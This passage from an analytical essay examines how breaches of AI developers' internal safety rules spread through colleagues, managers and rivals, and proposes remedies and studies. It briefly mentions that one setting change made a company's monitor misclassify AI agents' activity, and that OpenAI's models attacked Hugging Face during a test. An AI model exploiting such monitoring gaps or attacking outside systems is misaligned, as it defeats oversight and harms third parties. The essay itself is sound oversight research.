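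Anthropic said that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It then changed the rules, setting the interval between tests at six months, which it said would avoid rushed work, and clarifying the ambiguous text about replacing tests. The lapses were by teams, the explanations did not mention rivals, and the company was judging itself, but the review shows how a breach can lead to a rule change. A count of missed testing deadlines might fall after October 2024 simply because the deadline had moved. Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

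Better data may exist inside the companies. Anthropic's policy requires a record of each report of noncompliance and, roughly once a year, an outside review of whether the company followed its main procedures. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, written when OpenAI was the only major developer that had published its policy, left open whether OpenAI would publish figures on how staff use its reporting channel. Such figures would be hard to interpret on their own, since ten reports in a year could mean that staff report every small slip or that they break rules hundreds of times and seldom report it.

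## What the evidence implies for staff at AI developers

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that, for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the rule from an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, who presents it as an experiment. Anthropic's researchers may find the rule hard to keep. Suppose that on day five a researcher has a slow experiment that the new model could finish overnight, and hears that a colleague is already using the model or that a rival company has no waiting period. Either report might change how much the researcher would gain by breaking the rule, how likely getting caught seems, whether enough others seem to comply, or how guilty the researcher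 would feel.

### What a rival can change

The researcher gains little money by helping Anthropic stay ahead. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a $1 trillion public company. Suppose the overnight run makes the company 0.01% more valuable, or $100 million, which is a generous figure for one experiment. A researcher with $3 million in shares would gain $300, and would lose far more if dismissed. If a lax rival made speed twice as valuable to Anthropic, the gain would still be only $600. A promotion or credit for a result may matter more, but researchers compete for those mostly with colleagues.

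Staff also know little about what goes on inside rival companies. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) argues that policymakers and the public have too little information about how developers use their own models, and that companies should disclose which uses they prohibit and what policies apply to staff. Employees of other companies are not much better informed. They rely on gossip, news reports that cover failures more than ordinary compliance, and colleagues who used to work at the rival and can describe one team as it was some months ago. With so few examples, people who cut corners will tend to assume that rivals do too.

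A rival's conduct is more likely to affect staff through their managers than through their own views of the rival. Suppose a set of safety tests takes ten days, and an executive worried about a competitor's launch allows six. The team can miss the deadline, report that it ran only some of the tests, or write up a partial set as if it were complete. The last would be a breach by staff, and the rival would be part of the cause even if nobody on the team had an opinion about it. A survey that looked for a link between breaches and staff beliefs about competitors would miss this effect.

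OpenAI's executives prioritized a release date when two employees warned them about poor monitoring. Business Standard's reprint of the story adds that employees and outside security researchers saw a pattern of neglecting security. Outsiders who reported bugs that exposed staff messages said the company at first disregarded their reports. Employees who see this may conclude that managers will tolerate shortcuts, whatever competitors do. Mills also reports that several employees of frontier AI companies think executives have lost touch with how severe the risks are. If they are right, executives set deadlines with less concern about the risks than their employees have.

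### What colleagues can change

Colleagues' breaches are often easier to see. The researcher's teammates would notice if results arrived suspiciously fast. But if one engineer approves another's access request without reading it, usually only those two know.

A researcher who sees a colleague use the new model for a week without consequences will probably lower their estimate of the chance of getting caught. That estimate may be wrong, because software records much of what staff do. But the monitoring has gaps. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that changing a single setting made the company's system misclassify the activity of its AI agents, which made monitoring much less likely. Employees who used such a gap to get around a rule could teach colleagues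 the method, as relatives in Norway seem to have taught each other about a tax shelter.

The effects on thresholds and guilt are harder to judge, because nobody has measured how many AI staff keep a rule only if enough others do. There is some evidence about what staff approve of. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior figures at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. An employee who thinks people at rival companies don't care about safety has reason to reconsider. But signing a statement is easier than leaving a better model unused for two weeks, and participants in the traffic-light task said that other people's approval would affect them somewhat less than other people's conduct.

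Colleagues probably have more direct influence than competitors on whether most staff follow safety rules. Founders and executives, who own much more of the company and can change its rules, are an exception.

### How AI developers differ from the settings studied

None of the studies of influence covered staff at AI developers. The main differences don't all push in the same direction:

| Difference from the studied settings | Likely effect on the spread of breaches |
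|---|---|
| The rules mostly protect outsiders | Weaker |
| A skipped check almost never causes visible harm | Stronger |
| Many staff chose their employer for its safety practices | Weaker, as long as such people stay in the majority |
| Staff are experts | Unclear: they understand the reason for a rule, but can also find reasons for an exception |
| Many rules are new or vague | More breaches, but less copying |
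| The stakes are very high | Unclear: both the temptation and the guilt are greater |
| Staff see rivals only through news and rumor | Weaker direct influence from rivals, and more mistaken beliefs |

In the experiment that took a dollar from a charity when someone jumped the light, participants' stated answers depended about half as much on what others did. That is the best evidence that peers have less influence on compliance with rules that protect outsiders, but the harm in that experiment was certain. Suppose a skipped safety check has a 1 in 100,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that hurts a million people. Each skipped check then hurts ten people on average, but an engineer who skips it 100 times has a 99.9% chance of seeing nothing go wrong, and colleagues watching will conclude that the check is a formality.

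Staff at some companies may be unusually committed to the rules. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that many recruits joined because of a responsible practice the company was known for. Such recruits are more likely to keep a rule whatever others do, which limits how far breaches can spread. But the mix of staff can change. Nolan's article reports a culture clash at Anthropic involving effective altruists, many of whom worry about catastrophic risks from AI, and people hoping to profit from its stock market listing.

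Anthropic's new waiting period is exactly fourteen days long, but its scope, "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", is vague. A researcher testing a safety method that might also make the model more useful could argue that the rule applies or that it doesn't. In the experiments with a yellow light, people took advantage of an unclear rule even when nobody set a bad example, and a bad example made little further difference. When a rule is vague, clearer wording would probably prevent more breaches than any information about colleagues' compliance.

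### Does a rival's laxity excuse a breach?

A researcher at an AI developer might reason that staff at a rival company are already using their newest model, so one more breach adds almost nothing to the danger. Developers make a similar argument in their competitor clauses. Williams and colleagues find this argument unusual, because it is hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulators also use a comparison, but they require a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so a careless competitor doesn't lower the standard. Biosecurity researchers sometimes argue that one more laboratory working with a virus adds little risk, but strict regulators oversee them.

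The argument is strongest for security, because a thief gains little by stealing a company's model weights if a rival has published those of an equally capable model. Williams and colleagues read the European Union's code of practice as allowing this comparison with open models for security, but find it less clear whether the code allows it for other risks.

Even a sound argument of this kind justifies changing a rule rather than secretly breaking it. An employee who breaks the rule alone can't meet the conditions in OpenAI's clause, such as announcing the change, and everyone else keeps relying on a safeguard that is no longer in place.

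Whether the argument holds also depends on how many people act on it. Suppose ten engineers each run an independent check that catches half of all dangerous flaws. With all ten checks, about one flaw in 1,000 gets through. The first engineer to skip a check raises that by about 0.1 percentage points, so "mine adds very little" is true. But each further skip doubles the number of flaws that get through, and the tenth raises the share from 50% to 100%. These figures are the same whatever a rival's engineers do with their own model.

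### Five hundred staff

Suppose all 500 staff at a developer have to follow the same rule and see a colleague break it. In the experiment with the Y-shaped path, seeing one violator among seven peers lowered compliance by 5.7 percentage points. If staff reacted the same way, about 29 more of them would break the rule (500 × 0.057). If those 29 influenced others, the total would be about 43 with a social multiplier of 1.5, the value implied by the stated answers in the traffic-light task, or about 86 with a multiplier of 3, the rounded estimate for the military academies.

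These figures illustrate how much depends on the multiplier and are not a forecast, mainly because compliance in the experiment started at 60%, while nearly everyone may keep a company's rule. The violator may have tempted 9.5% of the people who would otherwise have complied (5.7 out of 60.2). If 99% of a staff of 500 normally comply, the same share would be 47 of those 495 people. Alternatively, the violator may have cut the odds of compliance by about a fifth, from 1.51 to 1.20. If the odds start at 99 to 1, the same cut leaves 98.7% of staff compliant, and only about one more person breaks the rule. The experiment is compatible with both interpretations.

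The multipliers come from other settings and may not apply to AI developers. A head count also treats all breaches alike, although one engineer who copied the model weights could do more damage than 86 who finished a course late.

### Remedies inside a company

A company could tell staff how many of their colleagues follow a rule. Such messages had only a small effect in the tax trials, and they may backfire when they also reach people who already comply. The company should therefore include the completion rate for security training only in reminders to staff who are late. It would have no reliable figure to publish for breaches that go undetected.

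There is better evidence for enforcement that staff can see, from the US safety regulator's press releases and the Austrian license-fee inspections. In the traffic-light task, seeing a violation made people less likely to comply, probably because the circles that jumped the light went unpunished.

Publicizing a breach can therefore help or harm, depending on what staff learn from it. A message that six researchers used the new model during the waiting period suggests that the breach is common and easy. A message that the company noticed within a day and withdrew their access gives staff a reason to expect to be caught. The company should keep the method out of the announcement until the method no longer works. It should not let people who commit serious breaches carry on as before, since misconduct seems to have spread from financial advisers who were caught but kept their jobs.

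The case for dealing quickly with the first breach is more indirect, because none of the studies varied how fast anyone responded. But the first violation people see seems to have the largest effect, and vehicle inspectors adjusted to a more lenient station within a month, so a new habit may already have settled by the time of a quarterly review. A quick response need not be harsh. An early breach sometimes shows that a rule is unworkable, and a company that openly changes the rule gives staff less reason to think that ignoring rules is normal.

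Colleagues can also report breaches that software misses, if they trust the reporting channel. Interviews for *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a campaign post, found that many employees of frontier AI companies don't know, understand or trust their company's system. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Transformer reported that under OpenAI's earlier policy, the company could dismiss most staff at will, which might cost them large future payouts, and reports went through the legal team that would also defend the company. According to The Information, OpenAI used to require departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep equity they had already earned, a policy it dropped after a public outcry in 2024.

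A promise in a safety framework doesn't guarantee a good reporting channel. The framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, promises employees anonymous reporting of noncompliance and protection from retaliation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave it 75% for encouraging staff to speak up. But in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), xAI averaged 1.0 out of 10, and Google had the highest average, 4.9. Some companies have improved their policies since. The law may not protect employees who report violations of company policy, because the state whistleblower bills of 2025 mostly covered reports of serious risks. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) advised a California working group to remove or qualify its language about violations of internal company policy. An employee who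 reports a colleague for ignoring the waiting period may be protected only by the employer's promise.

### Outside checks and agreements between rivals

In a third-party compliance review, an outside organization checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit and sometimes told reviewers about problems they had not raised with senior management. The improvement could be temporary if staff know the date of the review, so unannounced visits should be more effective. Reviews cost money and take up management time, and some staff may censor themselves. Reviews can also lead to information leaks. The paper cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies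 between 2000 and 2020.

Reviews might also make competitors more careful, as the Lyon dice tournament suggested. Homewood and colleagues argue that publishing the results could ease the pressure to release untested models, because rivals would have evidence that a competitor was taking precautions.

Embedded assessors go further by working inside the company with access like an employee's. METR sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks in March 2026, and in the summer METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR's access would now be ongoing and that Anthropic had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Charnock and colleagues favor continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every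 quarter. They expect staff to say more in informal conversations on site than through official channels.

So far the assessors have mostly examined AI agents and the systems that monitor them, not whether human staff follow the rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives them the wider job of verifying that a company adheres to its safety practices and commitments. Rivals may still learn little from their reports. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but competitors can't check the evidence and have to trust METR's judgment.

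Agreements between rivals would act mainly on the managers who set deadlines. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that AI leaders increasingly agreed that progress might soon call for a slowdown, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. In the version of the doping game with two stable outcomes, a credible promise by both sides could move them from the bad outcome to the good one, but a promise that neither could verify would change little. Amodei's plan follows this logic. Anthropic adopts embedded evaluators on its own, but wants companies to coordinate on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Some of that coordination would need government support.

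The safety measures a company takes alone are likely to require little sacrifice. Häggström, a longstanding critic of the race to build more powerful AI, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even over six generations of models, it would add up to only 84 days. Amodei, however, argues that careful companies can lead others to improve. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is a competitor effect that improves safety, but the only evidence for it is the recollection of an executive with an interest in the claim. It can also work only for practices that recruits can see from outside, which excludes how carefully engineers read the code they approve.

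### Two studies that could be done

An anonymous survey could give the first estimate of how often staff break internal safety policies. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, already runs a survey for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey has approval from Coventry University's ethics board, records no IP addresses, makes every question optional and uses questions only insiders could answer to check that respondents are genuine. Its questions cover raising concerns and the barriers to doing so. Randomized response would let researchers add a question about the respondent's own conduct, such as "In the past three months, have you approved a colleague's request for access without checking it as the rules require?"

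Suppose 500 people take the survey, and a die roll assigns each person a four-in-six chance of getting this question and otherwise a question about their birthday. If 10% have broken the rule, the estimate will have a margin of error of about 5.6 percentage points. If only 2% have, the margin will be about 5 points and the estimate will be statistically indistinguishable from zero. The method therefore suits careless approvals better than rare and serious breaches such as copying weights. Careless answers could also inflate a low rate, as in the doping surveys. Researchers could detect them with a control question to which nobody can truthfully say yes, such as whether they joined the company before it was founded.

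To learn about influence, the survey should ask each person how many members of their own team break the rule and, separately, how many people at a named rival do. It should also ask whether a manager has mentioned a competitor's release when setting a deadline. Researchers would then ask the same people about their conduct a month or two later, matching the answers with codes that respondents make up. Even so, comparing 250 people who think breaches are common with 250 who think they are rare would have a margin of error of about 11 points, so only a large difference would show up.

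An experiment could test whether information about rivals changes what staff do. Researchers could vary which true facts staff read, since deceiving employees about a competitor would be wrong and might be libelous. During routine training at another developer, some staff could read that OpenAI left safeguards off in the test during which its models attacked Hugging Face. Others could read about the monitoring of internal use that OpenAI has described since, and a comparison group could read something neutral about the company. The researchers would measure beliefs about the rival before and after, which few of the tax trials did, and then use company records to track staff behavior over the following month.

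The experiment should test a rule where a lapse does little harm, such as giving a reason for each request for access to ordinary files, because the news about OpenAI might lead people to break it. Detecting a fall in compliance from 95% to 90% would take about 430 people in each group. Teammates talk to each other, so it would be better to assign whole teams to the same group, which would require even more people and probably more than one company.

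The same experiment could separate the direct influence on employees from pressure that comes through their managers. In a quarter of the teams, only the manager would read about the rival's lapse. In another quarter, only the other members would, and in the rest, either everyone or nobody would. If compliance fell only in teams whose managers had read about the lapse, the company would do better to change how it sets deadlines than to correct employees' beliefs about competitors.
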